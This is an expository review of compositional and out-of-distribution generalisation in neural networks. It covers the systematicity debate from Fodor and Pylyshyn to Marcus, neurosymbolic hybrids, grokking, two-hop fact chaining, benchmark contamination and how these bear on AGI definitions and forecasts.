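# Compositional and Out-of-Distribution Generalisation in Deep Learning, and What Its Limits Imply for AGI Timelines

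## What compositional and out-of-distribution generalisation mean

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output, using a very large number of values, called weights, that are adjusted during training. It generalises when it succeeds on inputs that were not in its training data. Compositional generalisation is success on new combinations of parts that the network learned separately or in other combinations. If the inputs were very rare or impossible in training, success on them is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. Researchers disagree about how far current AI systems can do either. The answer affects forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and judgements about how AI systems will behave in situations nobody prepared them for.

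### Training and testing

Training usually starts from random weights. The network computes an output for an example, a loss function measures how far that output is from the desired one, and an algorithm called gradient descent shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. These steps then repeat with more examples. Large language models train on trillions of words, where each example is a stretch of text and the desired output is whatever came next.

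A network could reach a very low training loss by memorising its examples, so a low training loss is little evidence that it generalises. The standard check is to shuffle the data before training, hold some of it out, and score the network on the held-out portion. Both portions then come from the same source, and each kind of example appears at about the same rate in both. The check is easy to run and detects pure memorisation.

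Testing on a random split can miss failures on slightly different inputs. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, report that scores on GLUE, a popular suite of language tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year. They also list many studies in which networks with excellent scores on random splits failed on such inputs. Often the network had learned a shortcut. In one common task, it must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first or contradicts it. The people who wrote the examples had used negations so often in the contradictions that a network could get many answers right from the second sentence alone. New examples from the same source contain the same pattern, so a network that uses the shortcut still scores well on them.

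### Error under two distributions

The training distribution is the range and frequency of the examples a network learned from, treated as a probability distribution. Call it P, and let it range over pairs of an input x and its correct output y. If f is the network and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected error is

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)],$$

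which is simply the share of wrong answers in the long run. Replacing P with another distribution Q, say the inputs the network will meet in use, gives R_Q(f). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the relation as

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f).$$

This decomposition is true by definition, because the last term is just the difference between the two errors, but it locates the problem. A test on fresh examples from P estimates R_P but not the last term.

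No amount of data from P can fix that on its own. Zhao's proof considers a region A of inputs that occurs under Q but never under P, and two worlds whose correct answers agree everywhere outside A and disagree everywhere inside it. Both worlds produce the same training data, so a learner ends up with the same network in each. If the answers are yes or no, that network is wrong at every point of A in one world or the other. Its error rates on A in the two worlds, measured over all inputs under Q, therefore add up to A's share of those inputs, and the larger is at least half that share. If A makes up 40% of the inputs under Q, nobody can guarantee an error below 20% from the training data alone.

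So every claim of OOD generalisation rests on an assumption about how P and Q are related. A well-known bound by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and collaborators, for yes-or-no classification, shows what has to go right:

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P,Q) + \lambda^*.$$

Here d(P,Q) is large when some pair of permitted classifiers disagrees much more often on inputs from one distribution than on inputs from the other. The term λ* is the lowest total error on P and Q that any single permitted classifier achieves. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that making the inputs look alike may not be enough, because λ* can stay large even when d is zero. This happens when the same input has different correct answers in P and Q. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara.

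### Four kinds of novelty

Research on the subject deals with four kinds of novelty. An input may combine known parts in a new way, as most sentences do. It may be longer than anything in training, or need a longer chain of steps. Its appearance or surroundings may change while the task stays the same, as when a translation system trained on edited text is given noisy internet posts. Or the task itself may be new, like a game whose rules the player has to work out. The 2022 taxonomy of Hupkes and colleagues has six types and makes some finer distinctions, separating changes of language, subject matter and data collection method, which all belong to the third kind here. In real use, these kinds of novelty occur together. A coding agent that moves to a new company can meet unfamiliar tools, longer tasks and new combinations of old techniques at the same time.

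Systematicity and productivity, two older terms from linguistics and philosophy, correspond to generalising to new combinations and to greater length. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) divided compositionality into five properties, including these two, and tested each separately. Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts and rules, so someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". The term comes from a 1988 paper by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) repeats Fodor's best-known illustration, that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" through the right rules must also understand "Mary loves John". Productivity is the capacity of language to yield ever longer expressions from a finite stock of parts,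 and it is tested with sequences longer than any in training. The other three tests check whether a synonym leaves the output unchanged, whether a phrase keeps its meaning inside a larger one, and whether a learner applies rules even to exceptions, as English learners do when they say "goed".

Experimenters often use length as a stand-in for systematicity because it is easy to control, but this can mislead. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, trained networks to find the moves that turn one six-by-six board of digits into another, with up to nine moves per training example. Their largest network solved 79.6% of ordinary unseen boards, but only 55.3% of a set designed so that moves interact and partly cancel each other. The gap remained even when solutions were no longer than those in training, so length cannot be the whole explanation. However,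 the network had 88 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and larger networks were still scoring higher than smaller ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a toy robot takes commands made of a verb (walk, run, look or jump), a direction (ahead, left or right) and a count (once, twice or three times). That gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 commands. "Walk left twice" means turn left, walk, turn left, walk. The training set contains all 27 commands for walk, run and look, but only one for jump, "jump ahead once". The other 8 jump commands are the test set.

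Every part of the test has appeared in training. "Left" occurred in nine commands, "twice" in nine, and "jump" in one. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, state the general condition. The correct output has the form

$$f(x) = g(\varphi_1(c_1), \varphi_2(c_2), \varphi_3(c_3)),$$

where each φ translates one part of the command and g assembles the translations. Training must include every value of every part at least once, and the test consists of combinations that the experimenter withheld.

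A learner that finds this structure needs 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 translations and a rule for assembling them, and it gets all eight test commands right. A learner that memorises the 28 training commands whole gets all of those right and every test command wrong. If P spreads its probability evenly over the 28 and Q over all 36, the second learner's error is zero under P and 8/36, about 22%, under Q. A random split would have hidden much of this, because training would keep seven of the nine jump commands on average if the eight test commands were drawn at random.

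The 28 training examples are consistent with more than one reading of "jump". The word could be irregular, much as "went" is an irregular past tense in English, and "jump left" could then mean something else altogether. Choosing the regular reading requires a preference for the simpler account. People tend to have this preference, and much of the debate over neural networks is about whether the networks have it or can acquire it. Artificial-language benchmarks such as SCAN use the same design on a larger scale.

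### When nobody knows what was in the training data

The robot example works because the experimenter wrote every training command. Developers train large language models on much of the public internet and seldom disclose exactly what text they used. A pretrained model may therefore already have been trained on combinations that the tester believes are new, a problem Xu and colleagues call combination leakage. Hupkes and colleagues had a category for it in 2022, "assumed shift", for studies that did not check whether their training and test data differed.

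In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) could search the training data of the language model Olmo 3 because its developers had released it. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the later training material for items that share a test problem's logic but are worded differently. They found such duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Standard filters look for matching strings of text, and the best single method removed 6.5% of the duplicates.

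They estimated that duplicates made up about 4 in 10,000 training items. When they trained models on synthetic duplicates at that rate, accuracy on unseen items of MuSR, a reasoning test, rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. In their wider experiments, the gains mostly did not carry over to related tests. That suggests the models had learned the test's particular style of problem rather than reasoning in general. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because the related test they paired with MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it, and a gain would have been difficult to detect.

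Researchers have only partial workarounds. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) measures how unfamiliar a text is by its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). For models with public training data, perplexity tracked how often similar strings of words occurred in that data. But perplexity measures unfamiliar wording, so an old problem can look unfamiliar when it is oddly worded, and Spiesberger and colleagues found many such problems. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) returns to a closed world by training a model from scratch on simple machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors, then adding errors at a chosen rate. This is a clean OOD test, though typing errors are a fairly modest novelty. Other tests use puzzles that their makers keep secret, or mathematical problems that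 no one had solved.

Leaks of this sort raise scores, so they weaken evidence of success more than evidence of failure.

### How current systems work

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, each position in the text draws information from other positions, and the network computes from the content how much to draw from each. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

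Chain of thought means having the model write out intermediate steps before its answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can approach an unfamiliar problem as a series of more familiar ones, though it also has more chances to make a mistake.

In-context learning means adapting to a task from examples or notes in the input, without changing the weights. Zhao compares the examples in a prompt to a tiny dataset from the target distribution. The model may infer the new task from them, or infer the wrong rule if they are unrepresentative.

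Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a further stage of training. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The training distribution then includes the model's own attempts as well as text that people wrote.

A harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and inputs during a task, can greatly affect the model's performance. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, in a standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A claim that a model can or cannot handle something new is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

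### Definitions of AGI, and three views

AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025), from a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, sets the standard at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and borrows its tests from the psychology of human intelligence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that GPT-5, the best system the team tested, scored 57%. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed that AGI must at least match the median human score on each of ten mental faculties. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, looks instead at how efficiently a system learns new skills. Kahn also reports that a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in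 profits.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that such definitions measure different quantities, and that more evidence about AI systems will not make them converge. Events in 2026 support this. In March, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had been achieved, using the ability to build a billion-dollar company as the test. In September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, he announced that AGI had arrived, and Fortune (2026) noted that his claim no longer mentioned the billion-dollar company. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that there would surely be trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot.

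The definitions also differ in how much generalisation they require. A system trained on nearly every kind of paid work could in principle meet the definition in OpenAI's charter while rarely facing anything new. Chollet's standard discounts skill gained through such extensive training.

Researchers hold three competing views of the evidence. Some think that current neural networks lack the mechanisms to represent and apply general rules, and that more training only widens the range of cases they can approximate. Others think that ordinary networks learn general rules when their training is large and varied enough. Chollet and others argue that networks can learn new skills but do so less efficiently than people, needing far more examples or computation.

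## The view that neural networks lack the machinery for general rules

The view that networks lack the means to represent and apply general rules is the oldest of the three, and it began as a claim about people. In the 1980s, psychologists called connectionists proposed that thinking is activity spreading through a network of simple units, and that the network's knowledge lies entirely in the strengths of its connections. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that a mind built only this way could have odd gaps in its abilities that real minds do not have.

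### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that can each infer A from "A and B". The first writes expressions on a tape and follows a single rule, which is to write P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears. The expression "A and B" physically contains an "A", and the rule responds only to the form, so it works for any two expressions of any length. They call this kind of machine Classical. The second machine is a network with a node labelled "A and B", a node labelled "A", and a connection through which the first node excites the second. The labels are there for the human reader. The "A and B" node has no parts, and inferring C from "C and D" requires separate nodes and another connection.

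Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. People who learned English from a phrase book could easily know one of these sentences and not the other, but native speakers who know one always know the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it likely that animals are systematic too, so that a creature able to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle could also learn to pick the reverse.

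A symbol system explains this because it builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same rules, so a system that can build one can build the other. A network allows systematicity but doesn't require it, since an engineer can wire up nodes for both thoughts or for just one. A network might infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". Since minds are generally systematic, Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that they are not networks of this kind.

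Fodor and Pylyshyn expected connectionists to answer that brains happen to contain only the systematic networks. They argued that this would restate the fact without explaining it, because something has to ensure that every network with a node for one thought also has a node for its counterpart, and the only mechanism known to do so was a Classical one. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, therefore read the 1988 argument as claiming that a network may well behave systematically, but nothing in an associative design guarantees that it will.

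Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued from productivity, the claim that human thought is unbounded, but they relied on this argument less because connectionists denied the claim. A Turing machine can be given more tape without changing its program, whereas adding units to a network changes its connections and therefore the machine itself.

### A dilemma, and Smolensky's reply

These arguments leave connectionists with a dilemma. If a network's representations have no parts, it cannot explain systematicity. If they do have parts, and its operations depend on how the parts are arranged, then the network is implementing a symbol system, much as transistors implement a computer program. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to that, but it would make the network irrelevant to psychology, which would study the program. They thought it hopeless to keep structured representations but process them only by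 association, because association is not sensitive to structure. The last option they left open was to use networks only for statistical inference, which they believed was a small part of thinking.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky tried to escape between the two horns. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, describes a way to store a structure as a pattern of activity in which no unit stands for any one part. Each role in the structure and each thing that fills a role is a vector, and multiplying them binds one to the other. In an illustration of Gary Marcus's, "John" is (1, 1, 0) and the role of agent, the one who does the loving, is (0, 1, 1). Binding them gives

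$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\0&1&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The nine numbers are the activities of nine units. The cast of "John loves the girl" is the sum of two such bindings,

$$S = \text{John}\otimes\text{agent} + \text{girl}\otimes\text{patient},$$

and swapping the roles gives "the girl loves John". The parts are recoverable. As long as the two role vectors are not multiples of each other, some vector u has a product of 1 with "agent" and 0 with "patient", and multiplying S by u returns exactly the vector for John.

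Smolensky concluded that networks can have constituent structure without copying the Classical design. Fodor and his collaborators disagreed. They argued that when a tape holds "A and B", the "A" is physically there and can have effects, whereas the activity of the nine units is a blend that does not contain John as a separate part. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor still held that Smolensky's solution did not work. By then other connectionists had built many models, and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) observes that it was generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge.

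Smolensky's construction shows that a network can hold a structured representation, but not that training would ever lead a network to use one. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, points out that applying a rule to a variable, or learning the rule from examples, takes machinery beyond what is needed to bind a value to the variable.

### Copying a number

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, tested this view with an experiment simple enough to check by hand. He trained a network to copy four-digit binary numbers. It had four inputs and four outputs, one for each digit, with a layer of hidden units between them. The training examples were all even numbers, such as 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, so the last digit was always 0. When given 1111 as a test, people nearly always answer 1111, but Marcus's network generally answered 1110.

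The training rule shows why. Suppose the units' activities lie between 0 and 1. Let h_k be the activity of hidden unit k, w_4k its weight into the last output, y_4 that output, and t_4 the correct digit. With squared error, gradient descent changes the weight by

$$\Delta w_{4k} = -\eta\,(y_4 - t_4)\,\sigma'(z_4)\,h_k,$$

where η is a small positive step size and σ′ is the slope of the function that squeezes the unit's total input z_4 into its output. The slope is positive. Every training example has t_4 = 0, so y_4 − t_4 is never negative and no step ever raises the weight. All the training that this output receives pushes it towards 0. The formula also contains nothing about the other three outputs or their correct values, so the network's success at copying those digits has no direct effect on the fourth.

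The input side has the same problem. The weights leaving the last input keep their random starting values, because any change to them is proportional to that input's activity, which is always 0 in training. When the test sets that input to 1, the signal reaches the hidden units through untrained weights, and the weights leading to the last output have learned only to produce 0. The digits can still influence one another through the hidden units they share, but Marcus argues that this isn't enough, because each output must learn separately how to use those units.

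A network can fail to generalise even when every input has been active in training. In a follow-up, Marcus trained a network to invert all sixteen four-digit binary numbers, turning each 0 into a 1 and vice versa, and to copy a number when an extra input signalled copying. The copying examples included only even numbers. The last digit had taken both values many times during inversion, but the network still failed to copy 1111.

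Coding the digits as −1 and +1 lets the last input's weights train, but Marcus reports that this doesn't seem to help, because an input that never varies carries no information about what should happen when it does. Putting the whole number on a single input does work. The output is then y = wx, the examples 10, 4 and 14 each require w = 1 (0 fits any w), and the network copies 15 correctly. But such a network can learn only straight-line functions, so it could never learn which telephone number belongs to which name.

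Sharing weights also works. If every digit passes through the same small function, y_j = σ(wx_j + b), then training on the first three digits fits w and b to handle a 1, and the same values apply to the fourth. A transformer partly has this property because it applies the same weights at every position. But it also receives information about each digit's position, so it could still learn that the fourth digit is always 0. Shared weights make the general rule easier to find, though the training data are still consistent with other rules.

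Marcus accepts that 1110 is a sound inference, since the last digit was never 1 in training, but he objects that people infer something else. In one of his experiments, seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to made-up sentences with a pattern such as "ga na ga". They then looked longer when sentences made of new syllables broke the pattern ("wo fe fe") than when such sentences followed it ("wo fe wo"). But people do not always generalise so freely. Marcus cites a study in which people adapted to false feedback about where they were pointing, and the adaptation weakened quickly with distance from the places where they had practised.

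Marcus also accepts that networks can represent rules. A network that connects each input digit directly to its own output digit has the same wiring as the copy circuit in a computer chip, and he counts it as an implementation of the rule. In *Rethinking eliminative connectionism*, Marcus (1998) limits his conclusion to the kinds of network popular at the time and suggests that an architecture implementing symbols might avoid the problem. People often remember this as the broader claim that neural networks cannot generalise outside their training data.

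### Joining networks to explicit rules

Neurosymbolic AI takes up that suggestion. Typically, a neural network handles perception or proposes answers, while a program with explicit rules does the logic, planning or checking. In one standard exercise, a network reads images of handwritten digits and a symbolic component adds them. The network doesn't have to learn addition, so the system should handle longer sums as long as the network reads each digit correctly.

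*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives the field's own assessment, drawn from a workshop held by the French research organisation CNRS. It calls the claim that neurosymbolic systems generalise better to unfamiliar combinations a hypothesis, and the successes it cites are in well-defined settings. For example, networks trained jointly with symbolic rules have generalised to adding longer numbers and to solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, with more disks. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a similar result from Tufts University, where a neural model of the kind used in robotics failed on larger versions of the puzzle while a hybrid with a symbolic planner generalised.

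Much of the assessment concerns two difficulties. Exact reasoning over many uncertain symbols can be intractable, and a symbol may not stand for the same thing in the network as in the rules. For example, a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights and still make all the right decisions. If those concepts are reused in an ambulance, which may cross red lights, the error could be fatal. In a simpler case, a network must label three images of digits so that the first two add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by labelling every image 0. The problem of generalisation therefore remains even with explicit rules, and some of it moves to the link between the symbols and the world.

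In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, however, Case and Danger present evidence that a hybrid can do better than either of its components. They wrote a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of the ARC-AGI puzzles, for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

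The two camps have in any case become hard to distinguish. Marra and colleagues describe symbolic methods as already central to the leading models, which use solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers while they work and learn from them during training.

### GPT-6 Astra's notes

In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable system than the earlier examples in this dispute, wrote itself a compact symbolic model of each unfamiliar game in ARC-AGI-3. In one game its notes recorded the level, the direction a hub was facing, the lengths of the moving parts and which control performed each operation. Marcus (2026), who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that it was "*extraordinarily* vindicating" to see an OpenAI product do this. He added that nobody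 knows how robust the ability is, which he called "THE key question", and that he expected it to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks.

The notes meet half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement for a symbol system. An entry for the length of one moving part is a separate piece of text, so it is physically present, unlike John in Smolensky's nine units. The notes also work like a tape, because a model can write more of them, up to its input limit, without changing its weights, which answers much of the old complaint about memory.

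The other half is whether Astra's operations depend on how the notes are structured. Astra scored far higher when the harness preserved its reasoning between requests, so the retained text evidently helps, but that does not show that Astra applies the same rule to every entry. A more direct test would swap two lengths in the notes, in a game unlike any in training, and check whether Astra's next moves change to match. Marcus's question about robustness is mostly about how often Astra would pass such tests.

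If it passed them reliably, it would fall under the implementation horn of the dilemma, as a network that runs a symbol system. That would count as a defeat for connectionism as a theory of the mind, but it hardly matters for a forecast about AI, because a system that merely implements general rules still has them. The result would also weaken the claim that designers must build the machinery in. Marcus notes that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so OpenAI may have added some symbolic component. If it did not, training would have been enough, probably with help from the algebra and program code that people have written. Marcus would then have been right that symbols help, and the advocates of ordinary training would have been right that a network can acquire them through training.

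This view risks becoming unfalsifiable if its proponents treat every failure as evidence that networks lack rules and every success as evidence that they have implemented some. Marcus's copying experiment avoids this problem because it specifies a network design, a training set and a predicted wrong answer in advance, which claims about neural networks in general usually do not.

Even when a network succeeds on many cases, nothing guarantees that it will succeed on the next. Good notes in a hundred games do not ensure good notes in another, and Willkomm and colleagues consider the 1988 challenge still open after testing small networks trained on many artificial grammars. An outside program can supply part of the missing guarantee. A proof checker rejects an invalid step regardless of what wrote it, which fits Marcus's expectation that Astra will do best where answers can be verified. But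 the guarantee covers only the formal statement, and someone still has to make sure that the statement matches what they meant.

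## The view that enough training produces general rules

Many researchers think that ordinary training will produce general rules in a network if there is enough of it and it is varied enough, so nobody needs to build them in. They point to the history of AI, in which systems that learn more from data have repeatedly outperformed those with hand-built structure. More recently, they have also pointed to studies of trained networks that found some general rules no one had built in.

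### The bitter lesson

The historical argument is best known from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton describes a cycle in which researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, the program improves and then levels off, and a general method that uses far more computation eventually overtakes it. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Over the few years of a research project, the available computation seems fixed, so human knowledge seems to be the only way to do better. Over a slightly longer period, the available computation grows enormously.

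The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Go programs succeeded about twenty years later by combining search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems that encoded knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

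The cases Sutton chose show which methods won, but not whether those methods learned general rules. A chess program applies the rules of chess without error because a programmer wrote them in. The vision networks also kept some built-in structure, notably convolution, which applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image. This kind of weight sharing would have let Marcus's network copy the fourth digit. The lesson is therefore a reason to build in little structure, but it leaves open how little. Sutton also has reservations about today's networks. A chapter of his 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is titled "Current architectures generalize poorly out of distribution".

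### When almost everything is familiar

Another argument comes from language models. Developers can shrink the last term in Zhao's decomposition, the extra error in use, by finding a learner that extrapolates better or by widening the training distribution. Training on much of the public internet widens the distribution until it covers most of what people ask for. A sonnet about value-added tax is probably a new request, but the training text contains plenty of sonnets, tax guides and comic verse on dry subjects. If nearly every request is like this, the error in use will be close to the ordinary test error, which developers know how to lower.

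Widening the training distribution cannot make it include every combination of concepts. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) treats an input as a set of k concepts with n possible values each, which allows n^k combinations. Ten concepts with ten values each have only a hundred values in total but ten billion combinations, and even enormous training sets contain a tiny fraction of such a space. The argument therefore holds only if a network trained on the parts also learns how they combine.

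One reason to expect enough training to produce general rules is that a rule takes up about the same amount of a network however many examples it covers, whereas memorising requires storing something for every example. For the toy robot, ten translations and an assembly rule replace 28 stored commands, a modest saving. With a thousand verbs, there would be 9,000 commands but only 1,006 translations. If training favours solutions that use less of the network, then with enough varied data it should favour the rule over memorisation. Researchers have observed this in a network small enough to analyse in detail.

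### Grokking

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113 (addition modulo 113), so 55 + 71 gives 13. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but did poorly on the others, as it would if it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump, first reported in 2022, grokking.

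The weights revealed the method that the network had learned, which is nothing like school arithmetic. It places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. At frequency k, the number a corresponds to the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113, and the network starts by looking up the sine and cosine of that angle. If θ is the angle for the first number and ψ the angle for the second, it combines them using a standard identity,

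$$\cos(\theta+\psi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\psi - \sin\theta\,\sin\psi,$$

and the matching one for the sine. A full turn of the circle changes nothing, so the remainder takes care of itself. Each candidate answer c receives a score of approximately

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where the α_k are positive constants. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single frequency, the correct answer would score 1 and the nearest wrong answers on the circle would score 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a wrong answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on another. If all five counted equally, then for 55 + 71 the correct answer, 13, would score 5 and the next number, 14, would score about −2. The network's loss rose sharply when Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies from its output,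 and fell by 70% when they deleted everything except those five.

The network began learning the general rule long before its test accuracy jumped. It memorised its examples during the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the rotation circuit grew steadily, with no visible effect on the test results, which improved only afterwards, as the memorised answers faded. Weight decay drove this change. It is a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, in this case by 0.1%, so a weight stays large only if the loss keeps pushing it back up. The rotation circuit fits the data with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so it gradually replaces memorisation. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never grokked. With enough training data, the errors on training and test pairs fell together.

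*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, reports that this account of competing circuits also predicted a new effect, which experiments confirmed. In "ungrokking", a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising when it is trained further on too few examples.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change in Nanda's network as a "transition from rote memorization to principled understanding". The change refutes the idea that gradient descent can produce only a table of cases. But the pairs were split at random between training and test, so each number appeared in about 34 training pairs in each position. The network also has no input for a number above 112. Weight decay favours solutions with small weights, and these need not follow the rule that people have in mind. In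 Marcus's copying experiment, every training number ended in 0. Always producing a final 0 fits those numbers with weights no larger than copying needs, so weight decay would not have helped. For weight decay to favour the intended rule, the training data must include examples that the wrong rules can fit only with larger weights.

### Chaining two facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found the same late jump in a task closer to what language models do, and also found where the learned rule stopped working. The task was to combine two facts. For example, someone who knows that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 can work out when Barack's wife was born. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 facts linking it to other entities. The training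 set included all 40,000 of these single facts and about 274,000 two-step facts, which gave the final answer without the entity in the middle. They built these two-step facts from 95% of the single facts, so the other 5% appeared in training only on their own.

The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on new chains had not yet exceeded 9.2%. After roughly 50 times as much training, it correctly answered nearly all new chains made from the 95%. On chains made from the other 5%, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

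The network succeeded because following the rule requires less storage than memorising the training set. Memorising would require storing about 314,000 facts, while the rule requires only the 40,000 single facts and at most one extra copy of each, or 80,000 in total. As this explanation implies, the network generalised sooner when the ratio of two-step to single facts was higher, while enlarging the world at a fixed ratio made no difference. At a ratio of 18, it generalised almost as fast as it memorised. However, such a world allows only about 19 two-step facts per single fact, so at that ratio the training set contained about 95% of all possible two-step facts.

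The network needs the extra copy because information passes through a transformer's layers only once, from bottom to top. Wang and colleagues traced the computation with the logit lens, a method that converts the activity at a given layer into the word it most resembles. They also swapped activity between runs on different inputs to see whether the output changed. They found that the layers up to the fifth retrieve the first fact and produce the middle entity, Michelle. The layers above retrieve the birth year, but they can't use the facts stored in the lower layers because the computation has already passed them. Training stores a fact in the upper layers only if some example uses it as a second step, and no example had used the 5% that way. The network still found the right middle entity for those chains, but its upper layers had no copy of the second fact.

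The network failed even though it had stored the relevant facts and learned to chain facts in general. This failure looks very much like the gap in ability that Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted.

This limitation comes from how the task runs through the layers, though, and other tasks avoid it. In a second experiment, the network had to compare two entities, for example by age. It learned to look up both ages at once in the same lower layers, and it succeeded on facts that had never appeared in a comparison. It also scored 99.3% on a harder version, in which some attribute values were missing from the training data and it had to infer them from other comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of the time, scored 37.3% at best on this version, even with the relevant facts in their prompts. Guessing would score 33.3%.

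The chaining failure has two possible remedies. If the lower and upper layers share weights, both steps can use the same stored facts, and Wang and colleagues report that a version of this change improved accuracy on the held-out facts. A chain of thought should also help, because once the model has written "Michelle", the next lookup can start from the bottom layer. However, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) finds that weight-sharing transformers that have grokked may still transfer poorly to new facts. It also finds that a network can grok without forming a general circuit and can form one without grokking, so a late jump in accuracy is unreliable evidence that a network has learned a rule.

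### Two routes to the same answer

Language models trained on ordinary text seem to use both kinds of solution. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied tasks of the form g(f(x)), such as giving the birth year of a book's author, where f maps the book to its author and g maps the author to the year. They gave each model ten examples and no instructions, and mostly asked for an immediate answer.

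Models that could do both steps separately often failed to combine them. Llama 3 with 3 billion weights failed in 20% to 100% of such cases, depending on the task. On four selected tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but it did not improve between 70 and 405 billion weights. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, failed in 18% of cases, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but how the models reached their correct answers is still of interest.

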